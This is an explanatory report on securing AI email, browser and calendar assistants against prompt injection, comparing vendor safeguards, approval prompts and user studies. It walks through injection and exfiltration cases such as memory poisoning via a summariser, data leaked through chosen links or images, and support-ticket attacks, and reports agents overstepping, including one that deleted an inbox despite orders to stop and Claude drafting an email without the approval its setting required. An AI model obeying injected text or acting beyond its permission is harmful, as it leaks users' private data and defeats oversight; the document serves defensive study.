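So a user can still have a logged-out assistant by choosing a separate browser and never signing in. But once the user signs in to a shop or a mail account for one task, the login remains for the next, which may be research on unfamiliar sites. Atlas's logged-out mode let the user choose for each task whether to stay logged out. When Claude Cowork imports logins, it leaves banking, email and single sign-on sites unselected by default, which protects the accounts whose misuse would do the most damage. Anthropic also strongly advises against using either of its browsers for anything involving sensitive information, including other people's personal data, which almost any work mailbox contains.

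Logging out of the browser also doesn't stop private data from reaching the assistant in other ways. Even in July, when the cloud browser could not sign in anywhere, ChatGPT could combine it with connected apps, and one of OpenAI's suggested tasks was to track a package using details from the user's email account. An assistant doing that reads private mail, opens web pages and enters information on them, so it has all three capabilities even with its browser logged out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product the company has since withdrawn, gives an example of how this could go wrong. A user asks for a restaurant for a group dinner and lets the agent check the calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page then directs the agent to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes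 how data can also leak from one connected tool to another within a single research run. To remove private data, the user has to log out, disconnect the apps and switch off the assistant's memory.

### Doing the work in separate stages

A developer can also keep all three capabilities but divide them between sessions. Email-Bot could run in two versions. One reads all 50 messages in the invented inbox and shows summaries on the screen, but cannot send or change anything. The other can send, but reads only the 20 messages that contain no outside text. The sales manager gets help with reading all her mail and answering part of it, but she still has to reply to new customers herself.

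Meta's one-way switch does something similar within one session by moving the agent from the open web to internal systems and disabling communication. Any hostile text from the web is still in the agent's working memory, but the agent can no longer send data out. The switch has to be one-way because restoring communication would bring all three properties together. Meta mentions only communication, but the developer also has to remove the agent's ability to change things. Otherwise, an instruction from a web page could make the agent delete internal records or save a file that leaks data later, as in ReLeak.

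OpenAI gives similar advice to developers who build on its research feature. *Deep research* suggests calling the model first with web search on and no access to private sources, then again with web search off and a connection to the sensitive data. The connection usually follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. OpenAI warns that this connection can also leak data. An untrustworthy operator of the connected server can answer a search with no results and a note asking the model to put all the customer data into its next query.

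Suppose the sales manager is meeting a hotel chain tomorrow and wants the assistant to write a briefing from the web and her mail, then send it to two colleagues. Her request names the chain, so the assistant can search the web first, and its searches reveal little more than her interest in the company. It then loses web access before opening her mail and calendar, writes the briefing, and shows it on her screen. A hostile page could still plant a false claim in the briefing, but it could not steal her mail.

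The first thing lost is the ability to research questions that come up in the mail. If the hotel's buyer mentions a rival supplier in an email, the assistant can't look up that rival's prices, because it would be going back to the web with the user's mail in its memory. It can put the question at the end of the briefing for her to type into a fresh session. That works for one or two questions, but not for research in which each answer raises the next question. For developers who need private data first, OpenAI suggests having a second model inspect each outgoing search, but that gives up the certainty of having no connection at all.

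The assistant can't send the briefing either, because it has no means of sending after the switch. Passing the text to a new session that can send mail wouldn't solve this, since that session would have private data from her mailbox, wording that strangers may have influenced, and the power to send. She can mail the briefing to her colleagues herself, which takes a minute.

### What a summary carries with it

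A summary the assistant writes after reading hostile text can still be unsafe, which is easy to miss because the assistant wrote it. If the model obeys an instruction in that text to copy certain sentences into its summary, those sentences reach the next session as if they were the assistant's own notes.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with an assistant's long-term memory. The team used Amazon's Bedrock Agents service to build a travel chatbot that could book and cancel trips and read web pages. At the end of each conversation, a model wrote a summary, which the service added to the chatbot's instructions for later conversations. Developers can have the service keep these summaries for up to a year.

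The attack began when a user, at the attacker's suggestion, asked the chatbot to read a web page containing invisible text. The researchers had aimed this text at the model that wrote the summary, so it did nothing during the conversation. It imitated the markers around the recorded conversation, so that the attacker's orders seemed to be part of the summariser's own instructions. The summariser included them in the summary under a made-up topic. When the user came back days later to book another trip, the chatbot made the booking, but it also put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with its page-reading tool. Neither conversation showed the user any sign of the attack.

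The attacker's position was stronger in the new session, because text that had entered as part of a web page was now among the chatbot's system instructions, which models tend to give more weight. A developer who counted capabilities session by session could have missed this, since the second conversation involved no hostile page.

Unit 42 ran the test with little protection, leaving Amazon's optional filter for prompt attacks off. Amazon replied that switching the filter on provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in tools can stop this particular attack, though it considers prompt injection in general unsolved. It published one working demonstration and no success rate, and its parent company sells protection of this kind. The test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a product with its defences on, but it does show that starting a new session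 is not a safeguard by itself when a model decides what to carry over. OpenAI's guide for companies recommends isolating and reviewing anything an agent remembers, so that these memories can't silently redirect sensitive actions.

A developer can make the handover between sessions safer by passing on less. If the session that reads a stranger's invitation may return only a date, a time and a yes or no, and ordinary code rejects anything else, it can't pass on an instruction. Designs that isolate untrusted text inside one task use the same idea. The restriction works well for moving a meeting, because a date and time are nearly all the next session needs. It helps much less with answering a complaint, because the reply depends on what the customer wrote. A value in the right format can also be false. For example, the bank account number on a fake invoice may pass every format check and still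 belong to the person who sent the invoice.

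## What is lost when outbound channels are closed?

Most vendors and critics who accept that an assistant must give up one of the three capabilities choose outbound action. Willison considers it by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. The invented inbox supports his view, since the sender filter there kept Email-Bot from reading 14 messages that needed an answer. If Email-Bot could read all 50 messages but send nothing, it could still draft those 14 answers, and the sales manager would only have to check and send them.

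Ordinary code can also enforce this restriction more easily than it can keep hostile instructions away from a model. A filter for hostile instructions has to judge what a text is meant to do, and the EchoLeak email read like any other work email. To keep data in, the software only has to detect outgoing data and block it. Security engineers call such a restriction deterministic, meaning that it holds whatever an attacker gets the model to do. But code can guard only the outbound channels its developers know about, and Copilot had several that Microsoft had overlooked.

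### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies this approach to a whole product. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for a small number of people who face advanced threats, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It limits the features that an attacker could use to get data out. Where OpenAI can't give a strong deterministic guarantee for a feature, it turns the feature off. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the effects:

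| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT can't fetch them and may not show images in ordinary answers |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | The user can't let it use the network |
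| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse them |
| Apps connected to a personal account | No live access and no changes, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Memory, uploaded files, shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

ChatGPT reads copies that OpenAI already holds, so a site's owner receives no request in which an injected instruction could hide private data. Unlike the staged briefing in the last section, this lets the assistant read the sales manager's mail first and then look up a rival supplier mentioned there, provided OpenAI has a copy of the right page. The prices on that page may be out of date, and the assistant can't check anything that changes by the hour, such as whether a hotel has rooms tonight.

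OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode stops all data from escaping, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Hostile text can also still reach the model in a saved page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode would therefore do little against the invoice email Barracuda described, which relied on a misleading summary to get an employee to pay the attacker.

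Lockdown Mode also leaves memory on, and a user can turn the mode off for a single chat. As with Unit 42's travel chatbot, an instruction that ChatGPT remembered from a locked chat might therefore make it send data out during an unlocked one. This is an inference from the settings, not a demonstrated attack, and ChatGPT doesn't save memories from every source. A cautious user would still turn off memory.

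### Email and calendar work in Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT can normally do much of a secretary's job. According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, its Gmail and Google Calendar plugins find emails, draft replies, check availability and create events. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* says that, where an organisation permits it, ChatGPT can move messages and send mail from shared mailboxes. It can also accept, change or cancel events on shared calendars.

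On a personal account, Lockdown Mode removes most of this, possibly including the ability to read the mailbox. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that personal accounts could still use connections that relied on copies of data ChatGPT had already synced. OpenAI has since ended syncing for individual Google accounts. Lockdown Mode blocks live access only where it conflicts with the mode's protections, so some live connections may still work. But a personal Gmail user probably has to paste or upload messages before ChatGPT can work on them.

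In a managed workspace, which an organisation runs for its staff, Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app, because some critical work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, a member in Lockdown Mode may use. OpenAI advises against allowing untrusted apps even for reading, because a search sends the query to the app's operator and so can leak data. It treats reading from trusted apps as a medium risk. OpenAI recommends leaving off any action that changes something unless an administrator can confirm that the change will stay hidden from an attacker.

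By that test, labeling the user's own mail is a medium risk, and emailing a new customer is a high risk. The table compares a personal account with a workspace whose administrator lets trusted mail and calendar apps read data but not change it. For personal accounts, the table assumes that the mode blocks live access to mail and calendars.

| Task | Personal account | Workspace with read access only |
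|---|---|---|
| Summarise unread mail | Only messages the user pastes or uploads | Yes |
| Answer a customer | Can suggest a reply to pasted text | Can suggest a reply, which the user sends |
| Find a free time for a meeting | No | Yes |
| Accept an invitation or move the meeting | No | No |
| Prepare a briefing from mail and the web | From pasted mail and saved pages | From the mailbox and saved pages, without deep research |
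| Sort the inbox | No | Can suggest labels |
| Pay an invoice | No | Can compare it with the purchase order, if both are within reach |

Someone who writes twenty careful emails a day loses little with the workspace version, since she would want to read each reply before it went out anyway. A company that wants routine questions answered at night loses much more. ChatGPT can run tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, but if such a task can't send anything, the customer waits until somebody comes to work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful but is still worthwhile for anyone handling sensitive data.

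### Which web addresses an assistant may open

Most people want live web pages, so vendors also use narrower controls that close one path and leave the rest of the assistant working. Ordinary code can do the checking for each of the five controls below.

| Control | Path it closes | What decides | Work it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only addresses that a public index already holds (ChatGPT) | Private data written into a web address | Code, then often the user if the address is unknown | Opening personal links, such as parcel tracking |
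| Open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned (Claude) | Private data written into a web address | Code | Following links from page to page |
| Load no outside images | Private data written into an image address | Code | Showing photos, maps and charts |
| Send only to approved recipients | Mail to an attacker's address | Code | Answering strangers |
| Save drafts but never send | All mail from the assistant | Code | Replying while the user is away |

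Checking the assistant's answer would not be enough, because the answer may show no sign of the theft. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), a team at eBay, built a test system in which an agent retrieved a malicious web page. Instructions in the page's preview, such as in its title or description, led the agent to send out sensitive information it was working with, even when its final answer looked harmless. The attack succeeded with a probability of about 0.89 in 480 runs. The agent used a small open model, qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, so the rate is weak evidence about the much stronger models in commercial assistants. However, EchoLeak showed that users of those assistants could also get a harmless-looking answer during a theft.

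OpenAI decides where to put such checks using source-and-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a designer can look for every route from a source to a sink and put a check on each. Meta's rule counts capabilities across a whole session, whereas this method lets an assistant keep a dangerous capability while restricting particular uses of it. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can give refunds, and whose employer caps them in software because it expects some customers to deceive the worker.

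Safe Url, OpenAI's check on web addresses, is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the model to find another way. The check also covers searches and page visits in deep research.

Recognising private data inside a web address is difficult, because an attacker can inject an instruction to disguise it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the company avoids the problem with a crawler, a program that records public web addresses as a search engine does and has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already recorded the exact address that ChatGPT is about to open, the address is unlikely to contain anything from the user's mailbox, and ChatGPT opens it without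 asking. If not, the model has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because such sites can forward requests elsewhere, as in EchoLeak. The lists can also contain mistakes. Willison relays PromptArmor's finding that Google's coding tool Antigravity by default let its browser visit a site built to record incoming requests for whoever sets up a page there.

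The index rule suits web research better than email. News articles and company home pages are public, but emails are full of links made for one recipient, such as those to track a parcel, open a shared file, confirm an appointment or leave a mailing list. A public crawler has normally never seen these links, so an assistant that handles email would often trigger warnings. In arguing against strict site lists, OpenAI itself says that frequent false alarms can teach people to click through without thinking.

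The rule also lets small amounts of data out. An attacker who owns many pages in the index can assign each one a letter or number, then inject an instruction to open the pages that spell out the private data. With 1,000 pages, each standing for a three-digit number, two visits would reveal a six-digit login code. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI acknowledges a letter-by-letter version of this trick. The blog suggests refusing to open the same address twice in a session, which would make the trick harder but not impossible. Lockdown Mode prevents it because ChatGPT reads saved copies of the pages, so the attacker can't see which ones it opened.

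A check also has to be in every version of a product. Embrace The Red, a security blog, reported to OpenAI in early 2023 that data could leak through automatically loaded images. OpenAI added a first check that December, but the blog reported that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. The blog also reported ways around the check, which OpenAI addressed around August 2025.

Claude's rule depends on where an address came from. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation for developers who build on Claude, explained in June 2026 that Claude could not open an address it had composed itself, only one that had already appeared in the user's message, in search results, in a page Claude had fetched earlier or in the output of some other tools. This would stop Claude from following an instruction to add the user's recent answers to an address and visit it. It would also allow many of the personal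 links that OpenAI's rule treats as unverified, since the sender of the email wrote them.

But the attacker can write addresses too. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site that offered Claude ready-made links and persuaded it to spell out information about the user by choosing among them. The rule allowed every visit because Claude had composed none of the addresses. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier chats. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it fixed it by no longer letting Claude follow links inside pages it has fetched. So if a supplier's home page links to a price list, Claude can open the list only if a search also returns its address or the user pastes it in.

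The exception for the user's own message is weaker in other companies' products, because their developers often paste outside text into that message, as Willison pointed out in 2025. Anthropic tells developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. It also suggests capping the number of pages Claude may fetch, which limits how much an attacker could learn from Claude's choice of pages, but it sets no cap by default.

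Blocking outside images takes the least away from the user. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat, an earlier assistant, in May 2023, soon after Embrace The Red reported the image leak. An email assistant can do nearly all its work in text, though a user comparing hotels or office chairs would miss the photographs. Allowing images only from approved sites is a weaker defense, as EchoLeak and ForcedLeak showed.

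### Replies and drafts

A list of approved recipients prevents an assistant from mailing private data to an attacker's address, but it also blocks the first reply to every new customer. A looser rule might let the assistant answer only people who have written in. This would allow those replies and still stop Email-Bot from forwarding password-reset emails to a third address.

The rule fails when the attacker is the customer, as in the customer task in the first section. He can hide instructions in his message telling the assistant to reply with the latest emails about another client's discount, and the code allows the reply because he became a permitted recipient by writing first.

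Researchers have shown this in customer support systems. Willison describes a demonstration by General Analysis against Cursor, a programming assistant connected to a Supabase database. The attacker filed a support ticket with instructions for the assistant to read a private table of access keys and add its contents as a new message in the same ticket, where the attacker could read them. Cato demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian's connection for AI assistants.

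The reply rule therefore also needs a limit on what the assistant can read while it writes the reply. Code could tie the order lookup to the sender's address, provided the mail checks have verified that address, so that customers could extract only their own records. The assistant could still answer "Where is my order?", but it couldn't explain that a dispute with a carrier had delayed the order if only internal mail mentioned the dispute. The code also has to set the recipients, because an email can name a different address for replies and the model might copy someone in.

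An assistant that only writes drafts can answer strangers without any of these rules, because a person sends every message. The developer can have the mail provider enforce this. Microsoft, for example, has separate permissions for reading and sending mail, so an assistant without permission to send can't send mail from the account even if an attacker has misled it. Some risk remains if the user sends a draft without reading it properly. A saved draft that contains an external image might also leak data when the user opens it, as the messages from Copilot Cowork did.

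Anthropic used a stricter version of this design for Claude's connection to Gmail and then gave it up. In July 2026 Anthropic described the connection as read-only, so Claude couldn't create, send or change an email. In August Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that Claude could now send replies, and called the earlier inability to send a notable omission. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can also forward mail, and by default it asks for the user's approval before each reply or forward. On business plans, the organisation can let its members turn off this approval requirement. Anthropic thus replaced a safe design, enforced in code, with one that relies on a person's approval.

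### Shared calendars and documents

Calendar notices let an assistant write to outsiders even if it can't send email. For example, the assistant described in Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* emails everyone invited to an event it creates. An event has a title and a free-text description, and ChatGPT can add small attachments to events on some shared Outlook calendars. An injected instruction could make an assistant create a meeting, invite the attacker and put the text of a private email in the description. The calendar software would then send the data as an ordinary invitation.

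An assistant can leak data through a shared document without sending a message. If the sales manager shares a price proposal with the hotel chain, the chain can see anything the assistant writes in it, including text copied from her mailbox. Willison reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated a similar leak on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. They posted a hostile request in a public project. When the project's owner asked Claude to look at the open requests, Claude proposed a change to the public project that revealed the names of the owner's private projects. Claude had only edited a file, but anyone could read the proposed change.

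A developer can have code check who can see a calendar event or document and allow the edit only if all of them belong to the company. OpenAI's advice to administrators also depends on who can see the result. The check blocks work that involves outsiders, such as editing a proposal with a client or moving a meeting with a supplier. It also covers only the people who have access at the time of the edit. If the sales manager shares an internal document with a client a month later, the client gets whatever the assistant wrote in it before then.

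For meetings, limiting what the assistant can write may work better than limiting who can see it. If it can only accept or decline an invitation, without a comment, the sender can receive only two possible replies. Letting it also propose one of the 80 half-hour slots in a forty-hour working week raises that to about 80, still far too few for one reply to reveal the contents of an email. A patient attacker could extract a short code by sending several invitations, so the software should also limit how many it answers from the same sender. The assistant could then handle most routine scheduling with outsiders, although a hostile invitation might still trick it into accepting a meeting the user doesn't want.

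## Can a person's approval replace the missing restriction?

Meta's rule lets an agent keep all three capabilities if a person approves what it does, and Claude's Gmail connection now requires such approval before it sends a reply. Under this arrangement, the sales manager's Email-Bot could read all 50 messages in her inbox, look up whatever it needed and answer the new customers if she clicked "approve" each time. But her mailbox would be safe only if she noticed the one request that an attacker had caused. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning to show that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail.

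### A test with 1,053 programmers

Anthropic tested how well people notice such requests, using programming work rather than email. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on the programmer's computer and can ask for permission before each one. For the study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

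Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
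| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check and the testers together would still have missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. The check alone missed 116, so adding the testers' judgement would have stopped only six more. The testers therefore added little as a second layer of defence, which developers often use to catch what the first layer misses.

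Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had already described such "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Fatigue can explain only some of the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the research company chose when to show it. People who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

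In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure proves little by itself, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read them, though they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently and not because they spot danger. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the individual prompts.

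It is uncertain how much of this applies to email. A shell command is harder to read than a message, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default in Claude Code. Its data from real sessions are consistent with the study. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a model graded the sessions, and users who choose manual approval may do different work.

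Commenting on Anthropic's post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the check let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The miss rate also depends on what the check has to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate by Anthropic that the check missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use.

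### Approval in simulated office work

No published study appears to cover approval in a live email or calendar product. The two closest experiments used simulated assistants, and their participants refused more often than Anthropic's testers did.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a fictional day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as replying to a dinner host and sending a colleague a meeting invitation, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. A group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and they approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones.

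That average includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved and many users might have welcomed. Without the call, the rate falls to 32%. About a third approved reading the private messages. Each decision took about eight seconds on average. Yan's assistant overstepped with no attacker involved, and participants risked no real money or privacy, so an approval could mean only that the participant liked the idea.

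Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, came closer to an attack. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent working on email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 broke a restriction that the user had set. The researchers gave four groups of 20 different amounts of information:

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
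|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as the recipient and file | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People made better decisions when they saw more, but they took about twice as long and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the last design's advantage over the log could be chance. Even with that design, people approved about one in four harmful requests.

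Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, so participants had reason to stay alert. An office worker might see one hostile request in a year. Anthropic's study is more realistic in this respect, despite its subject, because it placed one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

### What the person needs in order to decide

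Approval must first be a step that the assistant cannot skip. Yan describes a safety director at Meta who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her orders to stop. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow. If the software that sends mail cannot act until the user clicks to approve, the check doesn't depend on what the model has understood.

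Users can't always tell which kind of approval they have. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude, set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the setting's name suggested that a person would decide each time.

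The person also needs to see the exact action, including the full recipient address and the complete text, rather than the model's description of it, because a hijacked model could describe a theft as a routine reply. If the text or recipient changes after approval, the software should ask again.

The number of prompts also matters. If Email-Bot asked before labelling each of the sales manager's 50 messages, she would reach the number of prompts at which Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent designed for human supervision, which asks before it sends an email, submits a form or buys something, but not before harmless clicks and searches. A model uses the task's history to decide which actions are harmful enough to need approval, so hostile text in that history might influence its decision. For email, ordinary code could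 instead ask before every outgoing message.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the routine actions and left ten for the person, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, so they did no better than the people who decided on all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a long working day.

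An approval prompt has to show enough for the person to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31, the user had approved a command that didn't show its effect on the files, and in 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. A prompt can show much more about some office actions than others.

### A reply, an invitation and a file

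Approval suits a reply fairly well, because the person can read everything that will be sent. If a dishonest customer gets Email-Bot to quote another client's discount, the discount appears in the draft, and the sales manager will probably recognise it, though a temporary colleague covering for her might not. The software should show links and image addresses in full.

The recipient is easier to get wrong. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to send a sales report to a colleague called Lisa Wong. The inbox contains two messages signed with that name, and the newer one comes from an attacker's Gmail address. The unprotected agent replied to the attacker. An approval prompt that read "Send the report to Lisa Wong?" would have looked correct, and even the full address helps only a user who remembers that Lisa writes from the company's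 domain. Software could warn users when they have never written to an address before, but that warning would also appear for every new customer.

Carefully approving a reply takes about as long as reading a draft, so an assistant that sends approved replies saves the user little more than the final click compared with one that can only write drafts. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision for their best design. At that rate, 14 replies would take about eight minutes and 50 would take nearly half an hour.

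An invitation is simpler to judge, because the prompt can show the organiser's address, the time and any clash with another appointment, and the user knows whether she wants to go. She can usually cancel later if she made a mistake. But approval adds less if code already limits the assistant to accepting or declining without a comment. A developer might then reasonably let the assistant accept internal invitations without approval, to save the user's attention for messages to outsiders. If the assistant can write a comment, though, the acceptance needs the same scrutiny as a reply.

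Sharing a file is the hardest of the three actions to judge, because the prompt may show a familiar file name and an approved recipient while the problem is inside the file. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into the report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user wanted the auditor to receive a report, so she has no reason to refuse unless she opens the file and remembers that she asked for only the totals.

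Their preferred design shows her original instruction and, below it, a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This requires the software to record which material went into each file without relying on the agent's account. The design didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with this design and 7 of 30 with the plain log, though these numbers are too small to show much.

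Approving access to a live document doesn't cover what the assistant writes in it later, so the software would have to ask again before each edit that outsiders can see.

### Work that continues without the user

Many people want an assistant to work when they aren't working. Meta concedes that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background processes. Answering customers at night is a good example. If Email-Bot sends an approval request to the sales manager's phone, she has to judge a reply at dinner without the order in front of her. If it saves 30 replies for the morning, she has to review them all, most of them harmless, when she is in a hurry to start work.

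The alternative is to let the assistant finish its task before the user checks the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that this was the most common arrangement among agents at the time. But the user can't take back a message that an attacker has already received, and people are not good at noticing that something has gone wrong.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with simulated assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. In the email task, the assistant leaked information in a reply and deleted the evidence. Only 9.3% of people noticed anything unusual without an alert, and 15% did when an alert interrupted them. The alert helped much more in a web search task, where the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort users would need to check. They measured whether people noticed a problem,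 not whether they would have approved the action.

Reviewers of finished work can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they missed faults that produced no visible error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company imagined coming back to a finished task and judged the answer. According to Hossain and colleagues, the display that helped participants find errors faster also made them more confident when they were mistaken.

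In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Hossain and colleagues report that supervising an agent on manipulative websites helped people avoid the manipulation, but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. A user who watches every step is also no longer leaving the work to the assistant.

### Approving the plan instead

A user could approve a plan in the evening and let the assistant carry it out overnight. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people give plans some thought, and approving one plan replaces many prompts. If the assistant writes the plan before it reads anything from outsiders, a hostile email can't have influenced the plan.

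But the plan then can't include anything that depends on those emails. A user could reasonably approve "Read the new enquiries, look up each order and reply", and one of the replies could still contain another client's prices. If she approves each step instead, she sees the actual reply, but the prompts return and she may not see how one step depends on another, as with the auditor's file. An assistant can combine the two, as in the experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), where users first shaped a plan for a daily assistant and then approved or changed its actions one by one. This gives the user the most control but takes the most time.

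Yan also tested rules set in advance, which work like a small plan. One group chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That is more than in the group that decided on every action, although the comparison isn't exact because people saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. Choosing "never" for private information would not have blocked anything the task required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

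A plan protects the user best when it names the recipients and the files, and code enforces those limits. The sales manager could approve a plan to send Friday's sales figures, from one named spreadsheet, to five named colleagues. Email-Bot could then send them at midnight without asking again, and a hostile email couldn't add a sixth recipient. She can't write such a plan for the new customers, because she doesn't yet know who will write or what they will ask. If she approves "answer whatever comes in", she is approving replies she won't see before they go out.

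## Can models be relied on to refuse injected instructions?

If the assistant ignored hostile instructions, the sales manager wouldn't have to spot the one bad request among fifty. Vendors put a lot of work into this in 2026. According to Willison (2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its August article on Claude Code "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Vendors train the model to resist injections, and they also use a second model to scan what the assistant reads and another to check what it is about to do.

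Developers train models on tasks that contain injected instructions and reward them for continuing with the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of attacks collected from the company's automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models. OpenAI has built a model that writes injections, and *GPT-Red* (2026) explains how the company used it to produce attacks while training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had done the same with earlier versions since GPT-5.2.

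A scanner examines each web page, file or email that the assistant's tools return. Anthropic calls its scanners probes. When a probe flags a possible injection, it adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request, but Claude still reads the content. Some other detectors withhold the suspicious text or stop the task, which protects the user better when the detector is right but does more harm when it is wrong.

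An action check examines what the assistant is about to do and can ignore the wording of the email. An order to forward the mailbox leads to much the same action however the attacker words it.

### How auto mode combines them

Claude Code's auto mode uses all three. It lets Claude read and search files, and edit files inside the current project, without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands and contacting outside services, go to a classifier, which is another Claude model. The classifier is instructed to block when in doubt and first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before making the final decision.

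The second look makes auto mode much less of a nuisance, but it lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Actions | First verdict alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
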